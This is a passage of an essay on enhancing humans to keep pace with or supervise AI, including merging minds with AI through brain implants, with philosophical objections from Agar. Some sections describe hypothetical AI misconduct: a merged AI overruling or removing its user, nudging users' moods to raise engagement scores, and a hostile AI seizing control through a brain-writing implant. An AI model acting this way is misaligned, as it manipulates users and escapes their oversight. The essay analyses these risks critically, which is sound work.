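The best reply is that people may only need to understand or supervise AI. The hotel-review teams, in which people made the final decision, were right 69% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI alone. A court or a hospital might accept that four-point loss in accuracy to keep a person responsible for the outcome. Vaccaro and colleagues agree that beating the unaided human is a sensible goal wherever law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

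Human supervision of AI only works if the supervisor can catch some of the mistakes that matter. A person who can tell fake reviews from real ones 55% of the time is barely better than chance, so her approval of the AI's decision adds very little. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns against keeping a human "ceremonially" in the loop, and recommends giving authority to whoever has shown competence at each part of the work. This division of work also fits the finding that teams with separate roles did better.

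Enhancement is more realistic as a way to help people supervise AI than as a way to compete with it, because even a modest gain might let a supervisor do some tasks they otherwise couldn't. It is unclear how long that would last. AI's mistakes will become harder to see as it takes on harder work, and nobody has measured how quickly the ability needed to supervise it rises. Yudkowsky and Soares think trying to keep up with AI is doomed, but they still want humanity to enhance itself because smarter people might help find a way to avoid having to compete with a superintelligence.

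## Enhancing people while AI development is held back

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, and then to raise some people's intelligence above that of anyone now alive, so that those people can work out how to build such an AI safely. The enhanced researchers wouldn't have to keep pace with superhuman AI, because nobody would have built it yet.

### What cleverer researchers might do

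The researchers would work on alignment, which means making an AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem solvable in principle. But they think today's researchers are nowhere near a solution and can't tell a real one from one that only feels right. Alchemists had the same trouble with turning lead into gold. Such mistakes rarely do much harm, because scientists can learn from a failed experiment and try again. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence built on a mistaken theory to kill everyone, so nobody would get a second try.

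Their model of a better researcher is Einstein, who worked out general relativity from faint evidence, long before satellite clocks confirmed it. They hope that people "one or two steps beyond" him would notice when they were fooling themselves, and would expect to succeed only when they were going to succeed. This is a guess about minds that nobody has observed, and Einstein is mixed evidence for it, since he spent much of his last thirty years on a unified theory of physics that never worked.

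AI companies hope that AI will do much of this research instead. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem the best humans can't solve would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. Dario Amodei disagrees, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that well-directed AI systems will probably be among the best defences against carelessly built ones. AI's successes in mathematics give his view only limited support, because a computer can check every step of a proof and nobody has an equivalent check for a claim that an AI will stay safe. They do suggest that AI could help with any parts of the problem that people can make checkable.

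Yudkowsky and Soares say their plan for enhanced researchers can't run alongside AI development, because the researchers would need years or decades and wouldn't beat the AI industry in a six-year race. In their answers to readers of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they also concede that monitoring of a halt will eventually fail and that "some other off-ramp will be needed". They find enhancement the most promising off-ramp, though they want humanity to explore several. They invite people who dislike enhancement to support the halt anyway and argue about the rest later.

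### Which technology should come first

Nick Bostrom gave the general argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He calls it differential technological development. As Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence*, reconstructs it, people should slow down dangerous technologies, above all those that could end civilization, and speed up the ones that reduce such dangers. Applied to enhancement, the argument goes like this:

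1. Superhuman AI may arrive this century, and would be catastrophic if nobody knew how to control it.
2. People have to solve the control problem before the AI arrives.
3. More intelligent people are more likely to solve it.
4. So AI is less dangerous if it arrives after enhancement than if it arrives before.
5. Waiting for AI first gains little. If it goes badly, nobody will be left to enhance, and if it goes well, it can develop the enhancements itself.
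6. So people should slow AI down and speed enhancement up.

Betz also sets out the opposing argument from the same principle. Cognitive enhancement is itself a path to superintelligence, so perhaps people should slow it down too. According to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought that better human brains could contribute to AI progress. Step 4 therefore depends on which kind of research is sped up more by enhancement.

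Some invented numbers help here. Suppose that, at today's pace, alignment would take 40 years and superhuman AI would take 10. If enhancement makes alignment research *a* times faster and AI research *c* times faster, alignment finishes first only if

40/a < 10/c, or a/c > 4

Doubling the speed of both cuts the time to 20 years for alignment and 5 for superhuman AI, so AI still arrives first. *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), a post by tsvibt, a writer who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), makes the same point without the arithmetic. If a halt cut AI research to a tenth of its pace, superhuman AI would take 100 years, and alignment would finish first if a/c were above 0.4. Enhancement could then speed up AI research more than twice as much as alignment research, and alignment would still finish first. In this example the halt matters far more than the enhancement, which fits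 Yudkowsky and Soares's insistence on stopping AI first.

### Ways to get there

The gains from today's drugs and embryo tests are far too small for this plan. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), tsvibt sets the goal of producing many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above average. About one person in a trillion reaches that level, and far fewer than a trillion people have ever lived.

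The method tsvibt favours is germline engineering, which means making a baby from a cell whose genome contains many variants linked to high IQ. Choosing the best of ten embryos is a single, weak round of selection. Biologists might instead edit stem cells, pick out the best chromosomes, or repeat the selection over many generations of cells in a dish. tsvibt estimates that this could push a genome's polygenic score ten standard deviations above the average. A score that explains about a ninth of the variation in IQ has an accuracy of √(1/9), or one third, so the gain would be

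10 × 1/3 × 15 = 50 IQ points

That is a huge gain, but less than half of the 105 points in seven standard deviations. The estimate also depends on the untested assumption that the effects of hundreds of favourable variants add up in one person as they do on average across a population. The main technical obstacle is the epigenome, the chemical marks on DNA that help control which genes are active. Eggs and sperm carry the marks an embryo needs to develop, and biologists don't yet know how to put them on an engineered cell.

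Methods for adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. tsvibt puts an optimistic ceiling of two or three standard deviations on editing genes in adult brains, where many of the changes would come too late. Electrodes could instead link distant parts of one brain, but it would probably take more than a million connections to make a major difference. Current implants have fewer than ten thousand and kill more neurons than they record. A third method, brain emulation, would scan a brain and run it as software. tsvibt warns repeatedly that the numbers in the post's opening table, which compares the methods, are made up.

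### Cleverer people building AI

*HIA and X-risk part 2* is the fullest case against this plan, although tsvibt supports enhancement and doesn't believe every objection in it. Extra intelligence helps most where progress depends on difficult ideas. Large training runs depend heavily on money, chips and electricity, while exploratory work on new algorithms depends on ideas and can be done on an ordinary computer. Enhanced people would therefore speed up the exploratory work most, and regulators would find that work hardest to detect. A halt enforced by watching data centres would hardly affect it. Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban on AI research as well as limits on chips, partly because a few more breakthroughs might make superintelligence impossible to stop.

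Alignment research might also benefit less from the extra talent than AI development would. People building AI can run many experiments at once and see what works, so even moderately clever newcomers are useful. tsvibt describes alignment as a chain of steps in which each researcher must first understand the known obstacles, and says it rewards patience and humility as well as IQ. On this account, alignment gains mainly from a few extraordinary people, so giving a great many children a few extra IQ points would mostly help whoever was building AI.

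tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, gives the case in favour, starting with what philosophers call the reversal test. Would making people less intelligent reduce the danger from AI? If not, and if today's level is unlikely to be exactly the best one, then raising it should help. But the answer to the question could well be yes, because a duller humanity would take longer to build a dangerous AI.

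The post's better argument is that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones, just as it takes more skill to operate on a patient successfully than to cut one open. If a safe AI is much harder to design than an unsafe one, a shortage of good ideas holds back the safe one more. This seems right, but designing any powerful AI has also taken a great deal of talent, and more talent would speed that up too.

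tsvibt also expects cleverer AI researchers to see the danger and stop. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* doubted this, pointing out that millions of people already have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on the problem. tsvibt's provisional answer was that strategic judgment needs high intelligence together with other, rarer traits.

Another difficulty is that smarter people might not choose to slow AI development. In July 2026, AI researchers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research. Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI, lists chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. These people are clever enough to build the world's most advanced AI, and they are worried about it, but their companies are still building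 it. Amodei's reasons for carrying on include the benefits of AI and the need to stop authoritarian states from getting there first, and a higher IQ wouldn't remove either reason.

### Ideas that leak

*If Anyone Builds It* raises the concern that AI designers might exploit half-finished brain research. The risk is largest for emulation, because even a half-working simulated brain could be a major advance towards general AI, and its size wouldn't be limited by a skull. The risk is probably smallest for genetic selection, because a polygenic score doesn't explain how any variant makes a brain work better, so an AI designer could learn very little from it.

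But genetic selection is also the slowest method. A faster method could fit a shorter halt, though it may carry a greater risk of helping the people the halt is meant to restrain.

### A small group with unusual power

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "a crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses" and admit that people may reasonably fear the team would seize power. They think the danger is manageable if the team's members start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence slowly and work in a well-designed institution. They also argue that modestly enhanced humans, unlike an AI, would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else.

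An institution can screen adults for altruism before enhancing them, but it can't screen embryos for it. The first condition therefore fits the adult methods, but the plan also mentions genetic engineering. A child made for this purpose might also grow up to want to do something else.

tsvibt assumes that everyone would have access, on the grounds that restricting it would be impractical and would justifiably cause conflict. This avoids the problem of a chosen elite, but it also gives up control over what the enhanced people do, and some of them would build AI. Even with open access, the first group to benefit might stick together, make the same mistakes and persuade everyone else to trust them. tsvibt compares intelligence without matching wisdom to a three-year-old who wakes up with an adult's strength and a three-year-old's self-control.

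### How long the halt would have to last

A child conceived today would be old enough to do research in about 25 years, but germline engineering must be developed first. In the discussion under tsvibt's post, one contributor guessed that development would take 5 to 10 years with roughly $200 million to $1 billion in funding, for a total of 30 to 35 years. Another guessed about 50 years, expecting regulators to wait for a lightly modified generation to grow up safely before allowing larger changes. Adult methods don't require waiting for a child to grow up, but nobody has solved their basic problems, so a decade would be quick.

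| Method | Possible gain | Halt needed before enhanced researchers could start |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection as sold now | 6 to 7 IQ points | About 25 years |
| Germline engineering | About 50 points, in theory | 30 to 50 years |
| Gene editing in adults | 30 to 45 points at the most optimistic | Unknown; probably more than 10 years |
| Electrodes linking parts of a brain | Unknown | Unknown; probably more than 10 years |
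| Brain emulation | Unknown | Unknown |

These figures don't include the years the researchers would then need to solve the problem. AI tools for biology might speed up work on the enhancement technology, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, but the children would still take as long to grow up.

The slowdowns being proposed to politicians are much shorter than genetic enhancement would need. Amodei calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. In November 2026 he proposed laws that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The shortest genetic route would take about a hundred times as long as a 90-day wait. Each new generation of models would bring another wait, but ten of them would total only two and a half years. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that even this proposal met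 a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has proposed a much longer delay. Its *AI 2040* describes a scenario, meant as a recommendation and not a prediction, in which the American and Chinese governments put off superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies in several countries would keep developing AI slowly and openly, and the two governments would verify the slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group's members know a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China stand in the way.

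Ten years might be enough to enhance adults if someone found a method that worked, but it is too short for germline engineering. Even if that technology were ready in 2031, the first enhanced children would be about eight in 2040.

tsvibt's answer is that nobody knows when superhuman AI will arrive, so having enhanced people ten years sooner helps in every future where it comes late. That is a fair reason to fund the research now, and more money would make the adult methods less of a long shot. But it relies on AI progress being slow for some reason, and according to the July statement, the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

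## Whether merging would make AI safe

If AI development continues at its present pace, enhanced researchers will probably come too late to make AI safe. Some advocates think merging with AI would remove the danger without the help of such researchers. In a 2016 interview, quoted in *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, Musk said that if anyone who wanted to join with AI could do so, nobody would have to worry about an "evil dictator AI", because "we are the AI collectively".

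The argument for merging seems to be that a fast enough interface would turn a person and an AI into one agent, whose parts would all share the person's interests. Those interests would also have to remain the person's own as the AI became more capable and its maker kept updating it. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav looked for a clear account of how this would work, found none, and concluded that most proposals for merging only speed up the interaction between people and computers.

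### Connected parts with different goals

Connecting an AI closely to a person wouldn't guarantee that it shared her interests. A tapeworm lives inside a person but doesn't share them, and cancer cells come from her own body but multiply at her expense. Healthy cells, such as those in her liver, serve her largely because they can't survive without her. An AI on a company's servers wouldn't depend on any one user in this way. It would keep running after she died, with copies working for other people.

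Musk answers that the brain already contains parts that pull in different directions. A hungry person says "I'm hungry", although the hunger comes from her limbic system, and Musk expects an AI to feel just as much a part of her. But the AI in a merged mind might have its own goals and plan better than the cortex, which, as niplav points out, is not true of the limbic system. People also use the cortex to overrule the limbic system, for example when they diet. If the AI had the same control over the cortex, it would sometimes overrule the person, and she might not notice because the decision would feel like hers.

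An AI whose goals differed from hers could also have a reason to remove her from the system, since it couldn't fully achieve its goals while she was able to interfere. niplav assumes that the AI single-mindedly maximizes some outcome, and it isn't clear that today's systems do. Even if the AI didn't do this, a developer who wanted quicker results might remove her because she would be the slowest part of the system.

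### Which part would decide

Suppose a woman's goals and those of her AI half differ only slightly. She asks it how to invest her savings. It considers thousands of plans and puts three into her mind, and she picks one. Her choice is real, but the AI has made most of the decision by ruling out all the other plans. If it slightly favours plans that suit its maker, that will probably affect her savings more than her choice among the last three.

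A person merged with a much more capable AI would have a harder job than an airline pilot, who supplies almost none of the plane's power but knows where she wants to land and can tell whether the plane is going there. The merged person may not be able to tell whether the AI is doing what they want. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, expects the machine half to improve so quickly that within weeks or months the combination would basically be an AI system.

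Some people might also give up control willingly. A survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, quoted in the comments on niplav's post, describes Bostrom's speculation that people could hand over many of their skills to add-on modules. Modules that changed their users' values might give those users such large advantages that they outcompeted everyone who refused the modules.

The extended mind thesis gives less support than it might seem to for the idea that merging would make AI safe. *AI as IA* lists the philosopher Andy Clark's conditions for counting a tool as part of someone's mind. The tool has to be reliably available and easy to consult, and its user has to accept what it provides more or less automatically. That is reasonable with a notebook in one's own handwriting, but with an AI whose goals are in doubt, it means giving up the habit of checking. An AI that meets Clark's conditions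 more fully therefore leaves its user less protected against its mistakes.

### Influence from the machine to the person

A full merge would need a device that writes to the brain, which Neuralink's N1 implant doesn't do. niplav argues that such a device would make it easier for a hostile AI to take control of someone. People have always had to deal with liars and have some defences against them, but nothing has prepared the brain for interference with its neurons.

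An AI connected to the brain could be unsafe without being hostile. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025), in *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions*, consider an interface that a company trains to increase its users' speed or engagement. The AI might learn to nudge their moods or choices because that raises its score on those measures. Users could fail to notice, or explain the choices to themselves as their own. With a device that both reads from and writes to the brain, the brain and the AI also adapt to each other, which could alter the brain's circuits over time.

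This is a prediction about future devices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that current systems can't read arbitrary thoughts, and that consumer headsets give only rough estimates of states such as stress. They also claim that users can't see whether software has interpreted their brain signals correctly. That is too strong for a cursor, which visibly goes the wrong way when the decoder makes a mistake, but it is more convincing for software that acts within milliseconds on activity the user isn't aware of.

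The loop creates a problem for the shared-interest claim. A woman and her AI might end up wanting the same things because the device had changed what she wanted. Her agreement with the AI after the operation would then be poor evidence that it was acting in her interest. Kitamura treats doubts about whether consent is authentic as the main risk of brain-machine interfaces.

An interface that only reads from the brain would avoid most of this, but it couldn't make the AI's answers feel like the user's own thoughts. Shulman thinks nobody should let an AI they don't trust read from and write to human brains. If he is right, people can't rely on merging to make an AI trustworthy, because they need a reason to trust it before they merge.

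### Calling Grok by imagined speech

In late October 2026 Neuralink showed a prototype that connects its implant to Grok, the AI model made by Musk's SpaceX. Euronews' *Elon Musk'ın beyin çipi firması Neuralink insan beynini Grok'a bağladı* (2026) described it as connecting a human brain to Grok. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026), the user is a man called Kenneth, who was diagnosed with ALS seven years earlier. He imagines saying "Hey Neuralink" and then a task. The implant turns the imagined speech into an instruction, and a Grok agent takes over the screen to carry it out. In the demonstration, it opened YouTube. Several engineers stayed at his home for 72 hours and built eight new features there. He used another of these features to phone his wife for the first time in seven years.

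凤凰网 compares this with moving a cursor. Someone using a cursor may have to direct dozens or hundreds of small actions and watch the screen throughout, while Kenneth supplies one sentence and the agent works out the rest. He gets far more done with each instruction, without extra electrodes. But he also makes fewer of the decisions, and he finds out what Grok did by looking at the screen. Sending the sentence through an implant makes Grok no more likely to act in his interests than typing it would. The prototype is a valuable voice assistant for someone who can't speak, but its safety depends on Grok.

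Another Neuralink patient, Brad Smith, drafts replies with Grok's help. The news site Futurism reported concerns that this blurs the line between what Smith means and what Grok suggests. It also noticed that one of his posts contained several em dashes, which chatbots often use, though this is weak evidence because many people use them too. The general concern is still valid, because an AI that finishes someone's sentences will sometimes finish them differently from how that person would have.

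### Who owns the other half

Musk runs the company that makes the implant and the company that makes the AI it uses. Altman has similar ties to OpenAI and Merge Labs. OpenAI expects brain interfaces to benefit from AI "operating systems" that interpret what a user intends, even from limited and noisy signals. When a signal is noisy, the software has to guess, and the company that trains it influences the guesses. This doesn't show that any of these companies would misuse its position, but a merged mind would contain the interests of a business as well as the user's, and the business could change the AI after the user had agreed to it.

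Chatbot companies replace their models every few months, and customers who dislike the new one can leave. If the model were half of someone's mind, an update would change how she thought overnight. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026), an essay on medical brain interfaces published by MIT, recommends that makers log every update to the software that decodes or stimulates the brain, that independent auditors be able to check each one, and that patients and doctors be able to go back to the earlier version. This is sensible for a medical device, but someone who merged to keep pace with AI could hardly go back, because every update she refused would leave her further behind.

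Companies would also hold the data. When Neuralink used its participants' recordings to improve its decoder, both the participants and the company benefited, and the recordings are a commercial asset for the company. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* warns that without good rules, private firms could collect most of the benefit while patients carried the risk. There are precedents with less intimate data. *AI as IA* notes that Apple and Amazon employed contractors who listened to recordings of people talking to Siri and Alexa, and that over 90% of internet users accept terms of service they haven't read.

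Decoders have some natural limits. In one experiment, a decoder that reconstructed the gist of language from brain scans worked only after long training on each participant and failed if the participant didn't cooperate. A Stanford team's implant can decode inner speech, but it starts only when the user silently thinks a password, "chitty chitty bang bang". These are good safeguards, but the software has to process brain signals continuously to detect the password, so it matters whether that processing happens on the user's own device, as *Superintelligence, Superintimate* recommends, or on a company's servers.

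Merging a mind with AI would create security risks. *AI as IA* distinguishes between an attacker who steals brain data, one who seizes a device that the user controls, such as a robotic arm, and one who controls the signals going into the brain. Attackers could get in through the wireless links and software updates that many implants rely on, and regulators increasingly treat cybersecurity as a core requirement for such devices. A merged mind would have the weaknesses of both halves, and the AI half could make mistakes that no human would. The Conversation's *Merging our brains with machines won't stop the rise of the robots* gives the example of image software that mistakes a person for a bicycle after someone changes less than 1% of the picture.

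The last question about ownership is who can switch the AI off. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe an Australian woman with epilepsy whose implant warned her of seizures. When the company that made it collapsed, surgeons removed the device, which she said was like "taking away a part of me". Her case is good evidence for Musk's claim that a machine can come to feel like part of a person, but her attachment to the implant didn't give her any say over whether she could keep it.

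A switch that the user controls would be better, but she might depend on the interface too much to turn it off. The philosophers Sandy Boucher and John Kendall Hawkins, whose views Futurism reported, fear that people will become unable to function without their interfaces. An AI company can shut down a dangerous model and only anger some customers. If the same model supplied half the thinking of a million people, shutting it down would injure all of them. Merging could therefore make a dangerous AI harder to stop.

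Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose giving a brain interface the legal duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality that a doctor or lawyer owes a client. A second AI, called a guardian model, would enforce them. For instance, if the main model detected the brain activity that comes before a conscious decision to reach for a cup, the guardian would let it prepare the robotic arm but not move it. Enforceable duties would help protect users from a company that put its profits first. They would do less about an AI that was more capable than its guardian, and somebody would still have to make sure that the guardian was loyal.

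### What closer contact could do

People working on AI safety have mostly been unenthusiastic about merging, but closer contact might still help in several ways, such as by conveying what people want more fully than words do. niplav imagines an AI that presents possible outcomes to a person and reads her reaction to each from her brain. Such data might help developers train an AI to understand human values. But a reaction can differ from a considered judgment. A man trying to give up smoking may react warmly to the thought of a cigarette, and an AI that acted on his reaction would serve him badly. Shulman adds that an advanced AI trying to help would already understand very well what people meant when they spoke.

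An interface could also keep people involved in decisions, since they might be able to follow an AI's reasoning as it happened and stop it when it went wrong. niplav suggests going further and giving the human the work where an AI with bad goals would do the most harm, such as long-term planning, while the AI handles short-term tasks. Most talk of merging doesn't divide the work this clearly. But as with any one-time boost, the benefit would shrink as the AI did more work. If an implant doubled the share of an AI's work that a person could check, that share would fall back to its original level once the AI did twice as much.

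Musk's hope of spreading power is the most attractive part of the case. Many enhanced people with different aims could keep one another in check, whereas a single superintelligent system would have no rival. But if a million people were linked to copies of one model, one company could change them all with one update. Spreading power would require many independent models, or models that people could run and control themselves. Even then, *We have to Upgrade*, a post in favour of merging, raises the concern that "awful" people would gain as much power as good ones, and calls for people to become wiser as well as more intelligent. In *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety for good or for ill?*, McCay (2026) warns that better brain data could teach developers to build advanced AI more cheaply, so more companies and countries could build it and regulators would have more developers to watch.

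Some of the best uses of brain interfaces don't involve merging with AI. Shulman suggests that they might one day let the American and Chinese leaders verify that they were telling the truth about an AI treaty. That would require a far more reliable lie detector than anyone has built, and leaders willing to let a rival power examine their brains.

Merging best avoids the problem of goals if a person merges with an artificial extension that hasn't learned anything yet, rather than with a finished AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe an extension that uses the same basic design as the brain and gradually becomes part of it. Since it would learn everything as part of one person, it would bring no earlier goals with it. But it would also lack the abilities that make existing AI worth merging with, and might take years to acquire them.

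### How to test the claim

Merging would make AI safe only if the person's wishes decided what the merged mind did. Researchers could test this by linking the same AI to people who want opposite things, and then linking one person to several AIs trained towards different goals. If the person is in control, the merged mind's behaviour should vary a lot with the person and very little with the AI. Researchers would have to repeat the test as AI improved, because someone who can direct a weak AI may not be able to direct a strong one. A first test could use ordinary chatbots.

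They would also have to check that the device hadn't changed the person's wishes. She could write down what she wanted before the operation, then review her later decisions during long periods with the AI switched off. Some changes would be ordinary growth that shouldn't be prevented, so her judgment while disconnected would matter more than whether she still wanted what she had written down.

An AI that passed these tests would already be doing what its user wanted. Because merging needs a safe AI to link with, Shulman considers it superfluous as a way of producing one. That seems right. A link might still help such an AI follow its user's wishes as they changed, but the AI could also ask her.

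## Moderate and radical enhancement compared

Even if engineers ensured that the AI in a merged mind pursued only its user's goals, she might still have reason to refuse the merger, because it could change what she wanted or even end her existence. Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement far beyond the human range, and he has developed the worry about changed desires at length.

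Agar's *Humanity's End* (2010) mostly criticizes writers such as Bostrom who defend radical enhancement. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) he also defends moderate enhancement. Unlike Sandel and Habermas, he does not object to the means of enhancement. According to McBain's *Review of "Truly Human Enhancement"* (2014), Agar answers six complaints about genetic enhancement, including that it is less natural, less fair and riskier than improving a child's surroundings, and finds that none of them shows a difference in principle between the two.

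### Two ways to value an ability

Agar asks whether an enhancement is good for the person who undergoes it, not whether society should allow it. An ability can bring someone external goods and internal goods. *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (2014), a post on Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions, explains the difference with an example from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. A strong chess player may win prize money, an external good that she could also have earned in other ways. She also gets internal goods from the game itself, such as planning an attack or thinking an endgame through.

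Agar says that Kurzweil and many other transhumanists hold an "objective ideal", on which more ability is always better for the person who has it. The gains may shrink, so that a second 400 extra years of life adds less than the first, but they never turn into losses. Agar thinks people should also judge abilities by human standards, which he calls the anthropocentric ideal. By those standards, gaining 100 IQ points might improve someone's life, while gaining 500 might damage it.

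He considers both measures legitimate, and takes the value of an enhancement to be the balance of the two:

value = external goods + internal goods

External goods keep rising with ability, while internal goods often rise to a point and then fall. So a larger enhancement is worth having as long as the external goods grow faster than the internal goods shrink. Agar thinks radical enhancement goes so far that the internal losses exceed the external gains. His claim depends on the sizes of these losses and gains, which nobody has a way to measure.

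He expects internal goods to fall based on simulation theory, which holds that people understand someone else's action by running through it in their own minds. In McBain's example, anyone who has kicked a ball has some idea of what the footballer Lionel Messi experiences. Nobody could understand a robotic Messi whose abilities were far outside human experience in this way, so his goals would mean less to us.

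Agar makes a similar point about chess. Deep Blue stored 700,000 games and could evaluate 200 million positions a second. A player with the same capacity on a chip in her brain could compete with it fairly, but she would miss what Kasparov got from developing his talent over many years. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replied that people much cleverer than us would find problems hard enough for them. This reply works well if a person's own brain improves, because harder problems would then stretch her as today's problems stretch us. It works less well if she relies on a chip, because the chip would solve the harder problems too.

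AI mostly strengthens Agar's side of this argument. He always accepted that radical enhancement could bring great external goods, such as cures for cancer. If AI systems can find the cures, people can have them without radical enhancement. They could also keep the internal goods, just as many people still enjoy chess although programs can beat every human player. But this argument holds only while people control the AI and share in what it produces.

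### What a changed person would care about

Agar calls a change transformative if it alters someone's mind or body so much that she justifiably reassesses a wide range of her experiences, beliefs and achievements. One of his examples is the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people as they sleep. The victims keep their memories but can no longer love anyone, and they try to convert everybody else. McBain reports that many such changes are "rationally irreversible", since someone who has undergone one may no longer be able to see that it was a mistake. Users' satisfaction with a radical enhancement would therefore be weak evidence of its value.

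Growing up, like radical enhancement, changes what people care about, yet few adults wish they were eight again. Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, explains why he treats the two differently. He argues that parents shouldn't let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, however persuasive her reasons, because her adult self will be better informed. Most children want to grow up, so the adult's opinion matters to them. But an adult who doesn't expect to become posthuman has no such reason to defer to a posthuman judge, who might find her marriage or her love of Jane Austen worthless. Agar thinks we care about Austen's fiction because of what we learn from it about human beings.

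Agar and McDonald (2017), in *Human Enhancement and the Story of Job*, apply a biblical story to the debate. Job loses his livestock and his ten children, and God later gives him twice as many animals and ten more children. Twice the animals is generous compensation, but the new children don't make up for the dead ones, because Job loved those particular children. A radically enhanced person might also gain more than she lost by any count, and still have lost the particular things she loved. The comparison isn't exact, because Job can grieve for his first children, while the enhanced person may have stopped caring about what she gave up. It is hard to say whether that makes her loss smaller or larger.

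A change can threaten everything people value and still be an improvement. The Notre Dame reviewer pointed out that segregationists in the American South also saw the changes they resisted as a threat to their fundamental values, and wondered whether Agar was in a similar position. Agar might reply that segregationists could still see their mistake, and some did, whereas a transformative change might remove that ability.

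Agar's argument also depends on what people already value. He says his own values make it wrong for him to become a posthuman, just as they make it wrong for him to become a chimpanzee, though he doesn't think either is objectively inferior to a human. The argument therefore has little force against Kurzweil, who already values expanding who he is. It would also lose its force for most adults if they came to look forward to merging as children look forward to growing up.

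In *Truly Human Enhancement*, Agar goes further, saying that radical enhancement is "likely to end the existence of its human subjects". He argues that memories of things that still matter to people connect them to their past, and that someone with new standards would stop finding the old experiences worth remembering. Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, notes that philosophers use "identity" in at least two senses. One is metaphysical and concerns whether the same person still exists. *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* deals with a looser sense, in which a person's identity is how she sees herself and depends on the people and commitments she cares about. In this sense, someone could survive a merger with AI but have a different identity afterwards. The paper finds the worry plausible for radical cognitive enhancement, which might endanger people's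 relationships with those they love, but not for treatments that slow ageing. Merging with AI is a cognitive enhancement, so the worry applies to it.

### A mathematician and two offers

A mathematician might one day be offered two enhancements, neither of which exists yet. The first is a treatment that would improve her recall by 0.8 standard deviations, twice the effect of methylphenidate in healthy adults. She could keep a longer argument in mind and would forget fewer of the papers she had read. This is a moderate enhancement, because many living people have memories that good. The second is an implant linked to an AI that does most of the thinking. When she wondered whether a statement was true, she would seem to remember a proof a moment later.

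The treatment would probably raise both kinds of good. She would prove a little more, get more out of what she read, and still talk to her colleagues as equals. With the implant she would prove far more theorems, but she would lose the experience of being stuck on a problem for months and then seeing how to solve it, which may be why she chose mathematics over better-paid work. If the implant also let her really understand the proofs, she would keep one of the main internal goods of mathematics, and Agar's case against the implant would be weaker.

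The treatment wouldn't let her match AI, since the best systems already prove theorems that the best mathematicians couldn't. With the implant, she and the AI together would match other AI systems because the AI would be doing the work, but her share of it would shrink with every upgrade.

The treatment might help her supervise AI. Even after software has checked a proof, someone has to confirm that it proves the intended theorem, and a good memory helps because a mistaken definition may appear many pages before the line that depends on it. The implant could make her a worse supervisor of the AI inside it, because her feeling that a proof was right would come from the system she was supposed to be checking.

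A better memory would also help her compete with other mathematicians for a job, as long as universities wanted human mathematicians and her rivals didn't take the same treatment. The implant would help her less, because an employer who only wanted theorems could buy the AI without her. She would have to find work where the law or the public required a person.

In the rest of her life, the treatment would make it easier for her to follow a politician's record or the terms of a mortgage. The gain would be small, but the decisions would still be hers. Sutskever proposes something like the implant so that people can take part in whatever their AI does for them. But if Agar is right, the person taking part may no longer share the concerns of the woman who agreed to the operation.

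Anyone who wants to match AI faces a dilemma. Moderate enhancement preserves the person but isn't enough to match superhuman AI, and the radical enhancement that might be enough may not preserve the person. The other three aims require less, and the treatment helps a little with each.

### Beings of higher moral status

Agar also expects radical enhancement to endanger people who refuse it. He distinguishes three levels of moral status. Rocks have none, animals that can feel have some, and persons have the most. All persons have the same status, however clever or virtuous they are. He argues that a fourth level could exist, for "post-persons" with minds far beyond ours. People kill animals in medical experiments for the sake of persons and mostly think this justified. Post-persons could reason the same way about us. Douglas has described a hypothetical case of medical experiments on ordinary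 persons, without their consent, to help post-persons.

Agar illustrates the problem with a burning building from which a rescuer can save either a person or a cat. Most people think she should save the person. By the same principle, she should save a post-person rather than a person. Agar finds this unacceptable and concludes that nobody should create post-persons.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan denies that enhancement could raise moral status in this way. On his view, personhood is a threshold, and someone far above it has no more status than someone who has just reached it. The Notre Dame reviewer suggests that post-persons might have better moral judgment and agree with Peter Singer that people undervalue animals. They would then treat us better than we now treat animals. That is possible, but better treatment than animals now get is a low standard, and unenhanced people would have no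 way to enforce even that.

Avoiding radical enhancement wouldn't remove the problem if machines could also be post-persons. Agar thinks moral status would probably rise with cognitive ability, and a superhuman AI would have more of that than we do. It might still have no moral status, for example if it weren't conscious, and nobody knows whether it would be. But if its status were higher than ours, advocates of merging with AI could use Agar's warning to argue that people should enhance themselves to avoid having the lower status.

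### Whether the person survives a gradual merger

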